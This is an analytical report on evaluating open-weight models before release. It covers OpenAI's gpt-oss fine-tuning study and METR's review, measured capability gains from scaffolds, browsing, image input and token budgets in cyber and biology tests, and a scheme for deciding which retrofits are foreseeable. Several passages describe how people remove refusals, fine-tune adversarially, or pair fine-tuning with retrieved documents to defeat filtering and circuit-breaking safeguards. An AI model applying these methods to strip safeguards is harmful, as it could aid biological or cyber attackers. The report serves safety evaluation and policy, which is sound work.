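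The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

| Subject of METR's recommendations | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting better performance from the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
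| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The difference is probably one urgent request that METR considers only partly met. The other five, which METR classes as carried out, improved the study. For example, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated what models could do, and ran all the models again. In response to METR, OpenAI also included protocols with deliberate mistakes in the training data. It added data on refusals before and after fine-tuning, set out its assumptions about the attacker more clearly and showed how scores changed with more attempts.

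OpenAI only partly met the request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It replied that it makes that judgement through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasons for them.

This affects how much we can conclude from the results. On the multiple-choice test of practical know-how, every model beat the score of a strong individual expert (63%), but none beat the experts' combined answer (80%), so whether a model passes depends on the baseline. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in protocols. Much of the case that o3 and gpt-oss were below High therefore seems to have depended on that one test, although both also fell short on the new TroubleshootingBench.

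Other reviewers' urgent suggestions included using stronger scaffolding in all the tests, letting the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI declined because it had already tried this in part and expected little further improvement. That was a reasonable conclusion from its cyber results, but OpenAI did not test the richer scaffolds mentioned in the paper.

METR's review also had limits. OpenAI restricted METR to suggesting changes that could be made in 14 business days and didn't ask whether releasing the weights was wise. The early results OpenAI shared came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, so METR gave its advice before seeing how gpt-oss responded to the training. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve METR's text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison of what the draft and published versions of the paper said about the High criteria.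 METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### Whether the test affected the release

The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss a week before its planned launch. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on 12 July that the company needed more time for safety tests. Aidan Clark, who led the research, gave the reason that applies to every open model: "This one can't be deprecated." Altman had made a similar announcement the month before, according to Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned date. Altman didn't specify the tests, so it isn't certain that the fine-tuning study caused the delay.

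The study doesn't appear to have changed the decision to release gpt-oss. The model OpenAI released was below its High thresholds, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that the private versions were too. Wallace and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that the results contributed to the decision. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they no longer mention the decision and write that the results led them to believe the release would do limited new harm.

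The extra testing gave OpenAI much better grounds for releasing gpt-oss. But a test can only stop a release if some result would count as failing, and OpenAI hasn't published what that result would have been.

The study shows that a large developer can run worst-case tests in two fields before a release, and take outside advice on them, without a long delay. OpenAI had the training software, much of the data and a team used to this work. It didn't publish what the tests cost, and the seven-figure budget is the imagined attacker's, which may differ a lot from what OpenAI spent. A university laboratory couldn't easily copy the whole study, but it could run the written tests after making the two changes that mattered most in biology, removing a model's refusals and giving it a browser. Adding an image encoder would have been extra work for OpenAI, but it already made models that accept images,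 so it was better placed than most to try.

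## How much tools, vision and longer context add to dangerous capability

Whether developers should test upgrades depends largely on whether the upgrades add enough capability to push a model over a danger threshold. The cleanest way to find out is to run one model on the same tasks with and without the upgrade. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss lacks this comparison for terminal access, because every version in its cyber tests had a terminal.

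Most available comparisons use ordinary tasks, such as research questions and science exams, so they are only a rough guide to how much these additions help with dangerous tasks. The gains range from none to enough to turn failure into success. They tend to be largest when the developer hasn't already trained the model to use the addition.

### Upgrades expressed as training compute

Upgrades were hard to compare because researchers tested them on different benchmarks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the upgrade.

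Suppose a model trained with C operations scores 40, and a web browser raises its score to 55. If a model without a browser needs C′ operations to reach 55, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If C is 10²⁴ and C′ is 5 × 10²⁴, the browser has a gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a model with an upgrade beat a larger model without it. Such a case usually gives a lower bound on how much extra training compute would match the upgrade. For example, GPT-J with Toolformer's tools beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

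| Upgrade | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | more than 13 on one question-answering test | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Looking up similar text | more than 43 on one dataset, less on others | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
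| Agent scaffold (LATS) | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |

If gains like these held for dangerous tasks, they would undermine rules based on training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk, but with a gain of 20 it would perform like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵. However, each gain applies only to the tasks that the upgrade helps with, such as arithmetic for a calculator, whereas more training makes a model better at most tasks. Davidson and colleagues also had little confidence in any single estimate, though they thought the estimates were informative as a group.

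The models behind those figures had little training in using tools, so they could improve a lot. METR (2024) found much smaller gains for a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions and call functions. It gave 195 fairly easy tasks to agents built on successive versions of GPT-4. With the same simple software, the raw model completed about 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version about 30%. METR then added a browser, image input, better file editing and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions. The success rate rose to 38%, an increase within the margin of error.

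Most developers now train their models to use tools before release, so the 2023 figures probably overstate the gain from connecting a tool to a current model. They may be a better guide to base models, which some developers publish without this further training. Raw GPT-4's low score suggests that testing a base model is a poor way to measure what it can do once someone has trained it as an agent. However, METR had spent only a day or two trying to improve the raw model's performance.

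### Better software around the same model

Scaffolds still affect how well recent models perform, but the size of the effect varies a lot between studies. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 general-assistant questions with three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The second had the model write a full plan before starting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

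On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and the gap was 14 points when Starace counted those attempts as failures. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so planning may not explain the whole gap. The strongest of the three Claude models gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

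METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports almost no difference in time horizon between scaffolds. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI agent completes in about half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop as in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in one of METR's own scaffolds. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

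These findings are compatible. METR compared commercial products with scaffolds it had already used for many evaluations, while Starace's simple loop was an unmodified default. A competent scaffold may bring out most of the capability that scaffolding can add, and a poor one can miss much of it. A developer therefore learns much more from testing an open model with one well-built scaffold than with none, but may learn little more from a fifth.

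Gundlach, Brown and colleagues updated the 2023 work with data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that prices would take roughly two years to fall that much. The general scaffold could already use tools, so the comparison is between kinds of agent software. They note that the gains would have looked far larger against a baseline with no tools.

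Some scaffolds helped certain models and made others worse. On most of the benchmarks, changing the scaffold considerably reordered the models. This challenges the marginal-risk argument's assumption that a model behind its rivals will stay behind when all get the same upgrade. However, Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga that supports the assumption, in which switching among 33 scaffolds made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. A developer that relies on a comparison with rival models should therefore check the ranking with tools attached.

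Scaffolds can also improve after a model's release. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a 2026 paper, researchers had AI models write scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The scaffolds it wrote for itself helped somewhat, but those written by stronger models helped much more. An open model released in March could therefore perform better in December, with the same weights, because a newer model has written a better scaffold for it.

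### Tools in cyberattack and biology tests

The largest gain on a cyber test comes from *Incalmo* (2025), which describes a software layer for testing the security of networks with many machines. The model chooses the general steps and specialised programs carry them out. The researchers built 40 simulated networks, where leading models using existing methods largely failed to complete attacks. With Incalmo, the system reached the critical data in 37 of the 40. Small models with the layer also succeeded in most networks, and having the layer mattered more than model size.

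A developer that tested a small open model with only a command line would probably have found it harmless on these networks. But much of the capability comes from the added software, or scaffold, which works with many models, so withholding one small model would do little to stop someone who already had the scaffold. The result supports testing with strong scaffolds more than it shows that any particular model is dangerous. The researchers designed both the scaffold and the networks, so an independent test would be useful.

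Taking tools away from an agent has produced much smaller differences. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an experiment where evaluators removed the Python and command-line tools from two models before giving them capture-the-flag challenges. Scores fell slightly and the models used more tokens. The models usually found another way to do the same work, though one struggled without the command line. The evaluators hadn't fully blocked what the tools gave access to, so the small drop doesn't show that a terminal adds little capability. They suggest that future tests remove Python from the machine altogether.

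Written guidance seems to add less than tools do. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko and Islam, 2026) reanalysed 180 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges by an agent that already had security tools. The agent received one of four levels of documentation, ranging from 591 to 36,001 tokens. Success rates differed by at most 8.9 percentage points, or 4 successes out of 45 if the attempts were evenly divided, which could easily be due to chance. In other fields, similar guidance raises success rates by an average of 16.2 points. Chacko and Islam suggest that the benefit depends on how much the agent learns from its surroundings. An agent that gets detailed feedback after each command may need documentation less.

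An attacker can also improve an agent without giving it new tools. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model that solved 58% of a set of high-school cybersecurity challenges on its first attempt. They let the model retry, gave it longer attempts, had it revise its own prompts, changed its workflow and trained it on its own successes. With 8 GPU-hours, costing less than $36, they improved on the baseline by more than 40%.

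Part of that gain comes from allowing several attempts, which may not be possible on a live system. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help because it would have made it hard to tell whether the risk came from the model or the added information. Their result therefore shows why the baseline in a retrofit test needs careful elicitation too. If evaluators work harder on the version with a new tool than on the shipped model, they will credit the tool with gains that came from their own effort.

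In biology, most of the gains in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came from browsing and removing refusals, and a literature-search tool greatly raised scores in Meta's test of Code World Model. Both tests used written questions, which a model can sometimes answer by finding the right paper. The results are therefore weaker evidence about practical laboratory problems, where no paper describes exactly what went wrong.

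### What image input adds

Practical laboratory problems often involve looking at something. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* introduces the Virology Capabilities Test, which is designed around such problems. Sixty-eight virologists drew on their own work to contribute more than 500 questions about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. SecureBio had other experts review the questions and dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

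Virologists averaged 22.1% on virology test questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, which can read images, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when compared on the same questions they had answered. The test covers standard methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses, and it leaves out the most hazardous material, so a high score isn't a direct measure of danger.

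Models can also beat experts on the test's text-only questions. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that o3 did about twice as well on them as expert virologists, and that the best score rose more than fourfold among models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Developers often report results only for text-only questions. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 107 of them from a newer version of the test and warns against treating these as results for the full test.

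A rough calculation shows why the warning matters. In Meta's comparison, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on the text-only questions. If it got every image question wrong, its score on the full test would be

101 × 40.7% / 322 ≈ 12.8%

which is well below the experts' average. If someone added image input and the model then did as well on the image questions as on the others, it would score 40.7%, well above the experts. A 28-point gain is probably too high an estimate, because a model can often answer part of an image test from the text alone. SecureBio doesn't give separate scores for the questions with and without images, which would help to narrow it down.

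Researchers in other fields have measured the effect of vision directly by withholding images from models that can normally see them. *ScienceArena* (2026) gave 12 models the same 12 image-dependent questions from physics, chemistry and biology olympiads. The models averaged 72.8% with the images and 49.9% without them. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested three older closed models on images of materials from laboratory instruments. Withholding the images lowered their scores by 23 to 27 points, to only about 10 points above random guessing.

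Seeing an image can improve the final result less when it is only the first step of a long task. *Mr.LHDR* (2026) tests models on long research tasks that start from an image. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B gave the right final answer 7.8% of the time with the image and 3.9% without it. The image raised its score on the intermediate steps by more, from 26.9% to 39.3%. Scoring only final answers would have missed most of this improvement.

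All of these models came with image input. An encoder that someone else attaches to a text-only model may work less well, especially if they train it cheaply. Poor vision can even make a model's answers worse. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 2.4 points higher on one set of questions without the images. The 20-point gains are therefore a reasonable guide to what a well-built encoder might add, but too high an estimate for one built in a weekend.

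The lack of image input probably doesn't block any step that matters for harm, because a person or another model can describe the image in text. ScienceArena also tested the models with careful written descriptions in place of the images. Average scores were about 1 point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, although in chemistry the models scored 5 points higher with the images than with the descriptions. Someone with a text-only model could use a second open model to describe a photograph and paste in the description, without training an image encoder.

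However, these descriptions had passed a check for accuracy. A novice who photographs a failed experiment may not know which detail matters, and a general-purpose model may leave it out of its description. Missing image input is therefore an inconvenience that makes help worse, mostly for the people who need it most. It matters less in cyberattacks, where programs, commands and error messages are already text. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was of limited use for visual laboratory work, which is true of the model alone but not when users combine it with other software they can download.

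### Longer context and longer attempts

The evidence on longer context is mostly indirect, because the relevant cyber tests vary how long a model may work, not how much text it can consider at once. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the limit on how long a model could work from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which takes no particular skill from the person running it, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

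AISI found that each doubling of the token budget on its cyber tests adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A developer that stops testing at a low token limit can use this trend to estimate how well an attacker who uses more tokens would do, but only if the model is still improving at that limit. Crosley notes in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that the strongest models in AISI's reports were still improving at 100 million tokens, while weaker ones, including the open model GLM-5.2, had stopped improving. Large budgets may therefore have added less to the best open models of early 2026 than to the best closed ones.

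A token budget limits how much text a model processes during a whole attempt, while a context window limits how much it can take into account at any moment. A scaffold can keep an agent working after the window is full by summarising or deleting earlier text. AISI's results show that long attempts matter, but a model with a short window and a good scaffold might gain nearly as much from them as one with a long window.

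Other experiments suggest that the context window does sometimes limit agents. Wei and colleagues found that it could become a limit when they let the model take many more steps, particularly if the scaffold could not trim old text. In Starace's experiment, some attempts overran the 200,000-token windows of two Claude models, and he had to delete the oldest tool results before rerunning those attempts. Neither experiment measured how much a larger window would have raised the scores.

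A larger context window also helps little unless the added text is useful. The cyber agent in Chacko and Islam's analysis gained little or nothing from 60 times as much documentation. The effect should be greater when the added text contains something the model doesn't know, such as dangerous material that developers filtered out of its training data.

### How a search tool can undo filtered training data

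In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could still lack knowledge of dangerous biology after people had its weights. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all of the text for one model and first removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

The filter began with a list of key terms. Its strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version had a small AI model check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

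The researchers used harmless questions about related biology to measure what the filtered models still knew. Many of the original multiple-choice questions could be answered without knowing the biology, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test that didn't show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

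The team then attacked the models as someone with the weights could, by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly defeated one of those safeguards, didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

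The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing power wasn't much of an obstacle. Getting the training material would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

A search tool avoids that problem because the model needs only the document that answers the question. To test this, the team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the unfiltered model did well, and so did the filtered models, which had never learned the facts but could still understand the text.

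Another safeguard, circuit breaking, worked better against this. It trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down on harmful material, and it stopped models from answering correctly even when they were given the abstract. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. An evaluator who tried each attack separately might have concluded that a model with both safeguards was secure.

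Even 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, far more than most evaluators try, wouldn't reveal that a model trained on filtered data can still use what it reads. The filtering would look like a durable safeguard until someone added a search tool. Longer context could make the problem worse by letting the model read many papers together, though a single abstract fits in a short window. Developers who cite filtered training data as a reason to release a model should therefore test it with relevant documents in the prompt, which requires no training and very little engineering.

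In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a person with the same search tool might gain little from the model. Their experiment can't settle whether that's true, because the questions were trivial for anyone who had the abstract. It shows that filtered models can use dangerous information, but not that they can do more with it than a novice could. The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained to hold conversations or use tools.

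The Virology Capabilities Test would be a better way to compare a filtered model with a novice who has the same search tool, because non-experts couldn't answer the test's questions with a web search.

The table gives the best measured gain for each kind of addition.

| Retrofit | Best measured gain | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools, general tasks | More than 20 times the training compute on some tests (Davidson and colleagues) | Weak for current models: estimates from 2023 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to use tools |
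| Scaffold, general tasks | 28 points between the best and worst scaffold (Starace) | Moderate: same models and questions, but web tools differed; METR found no clear gain over its own scaffolds |
| Scaffold, cyberattack | From largely failing to success in 37 of 40 simulated networks (*Incalmo*) | Moderate: directly relevant, but the developers of the software ran the test |
| Search tool or documents, biology | Filtered models went from poor scores to good ones (O'Brien and colleagues) | Good evidence that filtering can be bypassed, weak evidence of added danger: small models and easy reading questions |
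| Image input | 27 points on materials images; 23 on science olympiad questions (*ScienceArena*) | Moderate for the value of seeing an image, weak for retrofits: models had built-in vision and the tasks were harmless |
| Longer context | No separate figure; up to 59% from a tenfold token budget in cyberattack tests (AISI) | Weak: a token budget measures the length of an attempt, not the size of the context window |

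## How to decide which retrofits are foreseeable

Some upgrades greatly increase a model's dangerous abilities and others add almost nothing, so a developer that can test only a few has to choose carefully. The usual answer is to test the ones it can foresee. EU law relies heavily on foreseeability, but developers have no agreed method for applying it to a model that other people will change.

### Possible, probable and intended changes

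A change is foreseeable if a sensible developer would expect it, given what it can find out before release. Many possible changes don't meet this standard, and developers don't need to plan for them. Foreseeable changes include many that the developer doesn't intend, because people often use a product in ways its maker never wanted.

The difference between foreseeable and probable depends on whose behaviour the developer is predicting. Suppose each of N people who download a model has a small chance p of adding a certain retrofit and sharing the result. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

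P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has 3 million users and each has a one-in-a-million chance of adding a particular retrofit, the chance that at least one of them adds it is roughly 95%. Three million is about a month's downloads of gpt-oss-120b, but many downloads are automatic or repeated, so the true number of users is smaller. Nobody knows the real chance per user either. Still, the calculation shows why "hardly any of our users would do that" is a poor reason to call a retrofit unforeseeable.

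A workable definition for open models is that a retrofit is foreseeable if a competent developer would expect someone to get it working on the model within a stated period.

### What EU law contributes

*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is the EU's general law on consumer product safety. A product counts as safe only if it presents no more than a minimal, acceptable risk under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Manufacturers must analyse the risks before putting a product on the market, and must consider other products that people will foreseeably use with it. These include separate items meant to "change or complete" the way the product works, which is close to a description of a retrofit.

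This approach suits a model with no fixed purpose, because it depends on how people are likely to use the product, not only on what the maker intended. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) confirm that the regulation covers software, including chatbots. However, the regulation protects consumers, while the people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have used it. More specific EU law also takes precedence over the regulation. It is therefore more useful as an example of how to reason about retrofits than as a source of duties for developers of open models.

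The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, fit less well. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means using an AI system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It covers AI systems, not the models inside them. It also depends on an intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

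CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of a company that uses Microsoft's assistant Copilot to screen job applicants. If Microsoft barred this use, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The developer of an open model could likewise forbid retrofits in its licence, which would make them misuse but no less foreseeable.

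The more useful part of the definition is its reference to other systems, which could be a terminal, a search engine or a second model that describes photographs. The Act also defines a general-purpose model partly by the fact that others can integrate it into many kinds of system, so a developer should expect them to do so. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines foreseeable misuse in nearly the same way, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

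EU law also uses foresight to decide who is responsible for a later change. Under the product-safety regulation, a business that modifies someone else's product takes on the manufacturer's duties only if, among other conditions, the change wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment. The new directive on liability for defective products defines such changes similarly. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. DataGuidance notes that the directive's recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

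Wording like this could reward a manufacturer for foreseeing as little as possible. The product-safety regulation limits this problem because its definition of a safe product covers what is reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the manufacturer wrote it down. Any rule on retrofits would need a similar safeguard, or it would give developers a reason not to think about retrofits.

### Who might make the change

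Whether a retrofit is foreseeable depends partly on who could build it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers a useful starting point by dividing possible misusers into four groups, from ordinary users to actors with a developer's own resources. An open release makes the model available to all four at once, and Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that the interaction between groups matters more than any single group. For example, if one professional team trains a good image adapter and shares it, ordinary users need only the skill to install it and the hardware to run it.

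Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, offers a more detailed way to describe attackers. The taxonomy, intended especially for open-weight releases, has six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing apps | Does what experts thought impossible |
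| Prior knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

A developer fills in all six for each attacker it is worried about. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for several months with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. Another is a five-person criminal group with at least $50,000 that wants results within a week. Zhang suggests that the criminals most need information about their target, while the researcher already knows the subject and would gain more from help with planning. If so, web search would matter more to the criminals and a planning scaffold more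 to the researcher.

Current practice is much looser. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that Magic describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power, while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little on the subject.

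The two schemes disagree about which changes are hard. Zhang ranks building tools and workflows around a model one tier below changing its weights. Concordia AI and Z.AI say that skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, but that agent engineering requires a professional team. Both can be right, since connecting a model to a terminal is easier than fine-tuning it, but making a group of agents work well together may be harder. A developer should therefore rate each retrofit individually instead of assuming that software changes are always easier than training.

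Cost excludes few attackers. LLaVA's recipe for adding image input takes about $280 in computing power, which is in Zhang's lowest tier. An adapter that takes 10²² operations to train needs about 2,800 GPU-hours at full speed, or $7,000 at $2.50 an hour. At a fifth of that speed, it would cost $35,000. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For retrofits like these, lack of skill is likely to stop more people than lack of money.

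Both schemes cover only people who might misuse a model, but many retrofits come from people who mean no harm. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, added image input to gpt-oss-20b as ordinary research. A developer that considered only attackers might decide that none could build a good image adapter and overlook the laboratory about to publish one. Developers should first ask who could build a retrofit and might share it, and then who could use it.

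### Six criteria and their hard cases

The most direct evidence that people will make a change to a model is that they have already made it to similar ones. Appendix 3.2 of the EU code also treats such precedent as relevant. But it can be hard to decide which models are similar enough. Adding image input to a 20-billion-weight model shows that the method works, but not that anyone will pay to repeat it on a model fifty times as large. Developers also can't use precedent to predict the first retrofit of its kind.

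Public tools make a change more likely because they reduce the skill it takes. However, a tool may not suit the model. Position interpolation, for example, was designed for models that encode a token's position by rotation, and a model that encodes it differently might need another method. The lack of a tool isn't very reassuring either, because AI models can now write scaffolds for other models, so a missing scaffold may appear soon after release.

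A developer can learn little from a retrofit's cost without considering who would pay it. The hard case is a retrofit that no likely attacker could afford to build but that a university or company would gladly build and publish. Once it is published, an attacker pays only to run it.

A prediction about retrofits can be checked only if the developer states the period it covers. Otherwise, the developer can always say that a retrofit was unlikely "soon". Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because a retrofit that arrives a month later is just as dangerous and the weights are still public. Twelve months seems reasonable for a leading model, because stronger open models will probably have replaced it by then. A small model that runs on cheap hardware may need longer. Zhang cites data on 272 terrorism cases from an American study, and 98% of those cases ended within three years, so three years would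 be a cautious choice.

Concordia AI and Z.AI also draw attention to "bottleneck capabilities", the ones that most directly determine whether a particular harm can happen. A retrofit that supplies one is worth testing. This criterion measures danger, not foreseeability, so a developer should score it separately. Because it starts from what an attacker lacks, it can reveal retrofits that nobody has built yet. It is hard to judge whether image input is a bottleneck, because a written description can often replace a photograph.

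Finally, a retrofit is foreseeable if the developer plans or advertises it. A developer's silence doesn't show that a retrofit is unforeseeable, and relying on this criterion alone would encourage developers to say less. The criterion also covers too much when advertising is very broad, since a claim that a model "works with any tool" would make every tool a foreseeable retrofit.

### Six candidates for an imagined model

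A hypothetical text-only model has 100 billion weights and a context window of 128,000 tokens. Its developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, trained the model to call tools, and advertises it for web research and programming. The model scores just below the danger thresholds for biology and cyberattacks.

The table scores six possible retrofits over twelve months. For each criterion, 2 means yes, 1 means partly or uncertain, and 0 means no. The scores for the first five criteria add up to a foreseeability score out of 10. The cost column covers anyone up to a professional team, including people with no bad intentions. The scores are judgements, and another evaluator could reasonably disagree with some of them.

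| Retrofit | Precedent | Public tools | Affordable | Likely within a year | Advertised | Total | Removes a bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Terminal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Multi-agent scaffold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Image adapter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Million-token context | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
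| Robot control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the developer tests any retrofit that scores at least 5 for foreseeability and at least 1 for removing a bottleneck. It also tests any retrofit it advertises that removes a bottleneck, whatever its total score. It would then test web search, a terminal, a multi-agent scaffold and an image adapter.

Web search and the terminal are easy decisions. Search could supply the biology the developer filtered out, and a terminal lets the model run commands it could otherwise only suggest. The scaffold gets a lower bottleneck score because the benefit of better scaffolds varies so much between studies. But it needs no training, and an ordinary user can run a good one once someone publishes it.

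The image adapter only just qualifies as foreseeable. The recipe is public, but someone still has to train an adapter for this model, and written descriptions of images can partly replace the adapter.

The million-token context is as foreseeable as the image adapter, but it stays off the list because the model can already handle 128,000 tokens and a scaffold can summarise or delete older text during a long task. It would belong on the list if the model had shipped with a context of only 8,000 tokens. The developer should also check the records of its cyber tests. If attempts fail because the model has lost track of earlier results, context is a bottleneck and the longer context should be added to the list.

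Robot control is the hardest to score. Someone will probably connect the model to a cheap robot arm within a year, but skilled laboratory work would require much better equipment, and a text-only model would need a way to see what the robot was doing. If the model could control a robot well enough for that work, it could remove a serious obstacle, because a novice with good instructions may still lack the practical skill to follow them. The developer could put robot control on a watch list and decide in advance what would move it to the test list, such as a published demonstration of a similar model doing delicate laboratory work.

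Reducing six candidates to four cuts the number of possible configurations from 64 to 16, and shortens the 21-run design to 15 runs.

### Arbitrary and outdated lists

The scores and the cut-off are partly arbitrary. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 would remove the image adapter from the list, and lowering it to 4 would add robot control. The other four decisions wouldn't change in either case, so people who disagree about the cut-off would still agree on most of the list. Adding up the scores also exaggerates some differences, since a retrofit with many precedents usually has public tools as well.

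A greater danger is that a developer might adjust the scores after seeing the results. Zhang proposes that developers describe their attackers before they test, and that an outside body check the descriptions and record them in a public registry. Developers could register their retrofit scores in the same way, and they should give a reason for each retrofit they leave out. Mougan and colleagues want researchers to document how their evaluations compare with others in effectiveness and burden, which would help show whether one test can replace another.

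Shared criteria would make different developers' lists easier to compare. Zhang cites six agencies that used different attributes to rate companies' environmental and social records, and the correlations between their ratings were only 0.38 to 0.71. Applying a common scale still requires judgement. Zhang, for example, describes the graduate researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, but places this person in the tier for people who run their own models.

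Lists also go out of date. Casper and colleagues write that open models are hard to evaluate at scale because their designs vary and new ones keep arriving, and a list of retrofits is hard to keep current for the same reasons. A developer can date its list and score the candidates again for each new model. It can also monitor public sites for modified versions, as Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest, although those sites usually don't show when someone has connected a model to a tool.

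Improving the list of retrofits after a model is public is too late for that model. This is a good reason to include retrofits people are likely to build over the coming year as well as those they have already built.

### Retrofits that aren't on the list

The opposite worry is that developers will treat a list as permission to ignore any retrofit that isn't on it. A company could test the four retrofits on its list, declare the model safe and not mention a fifth that its own engineers were already using.

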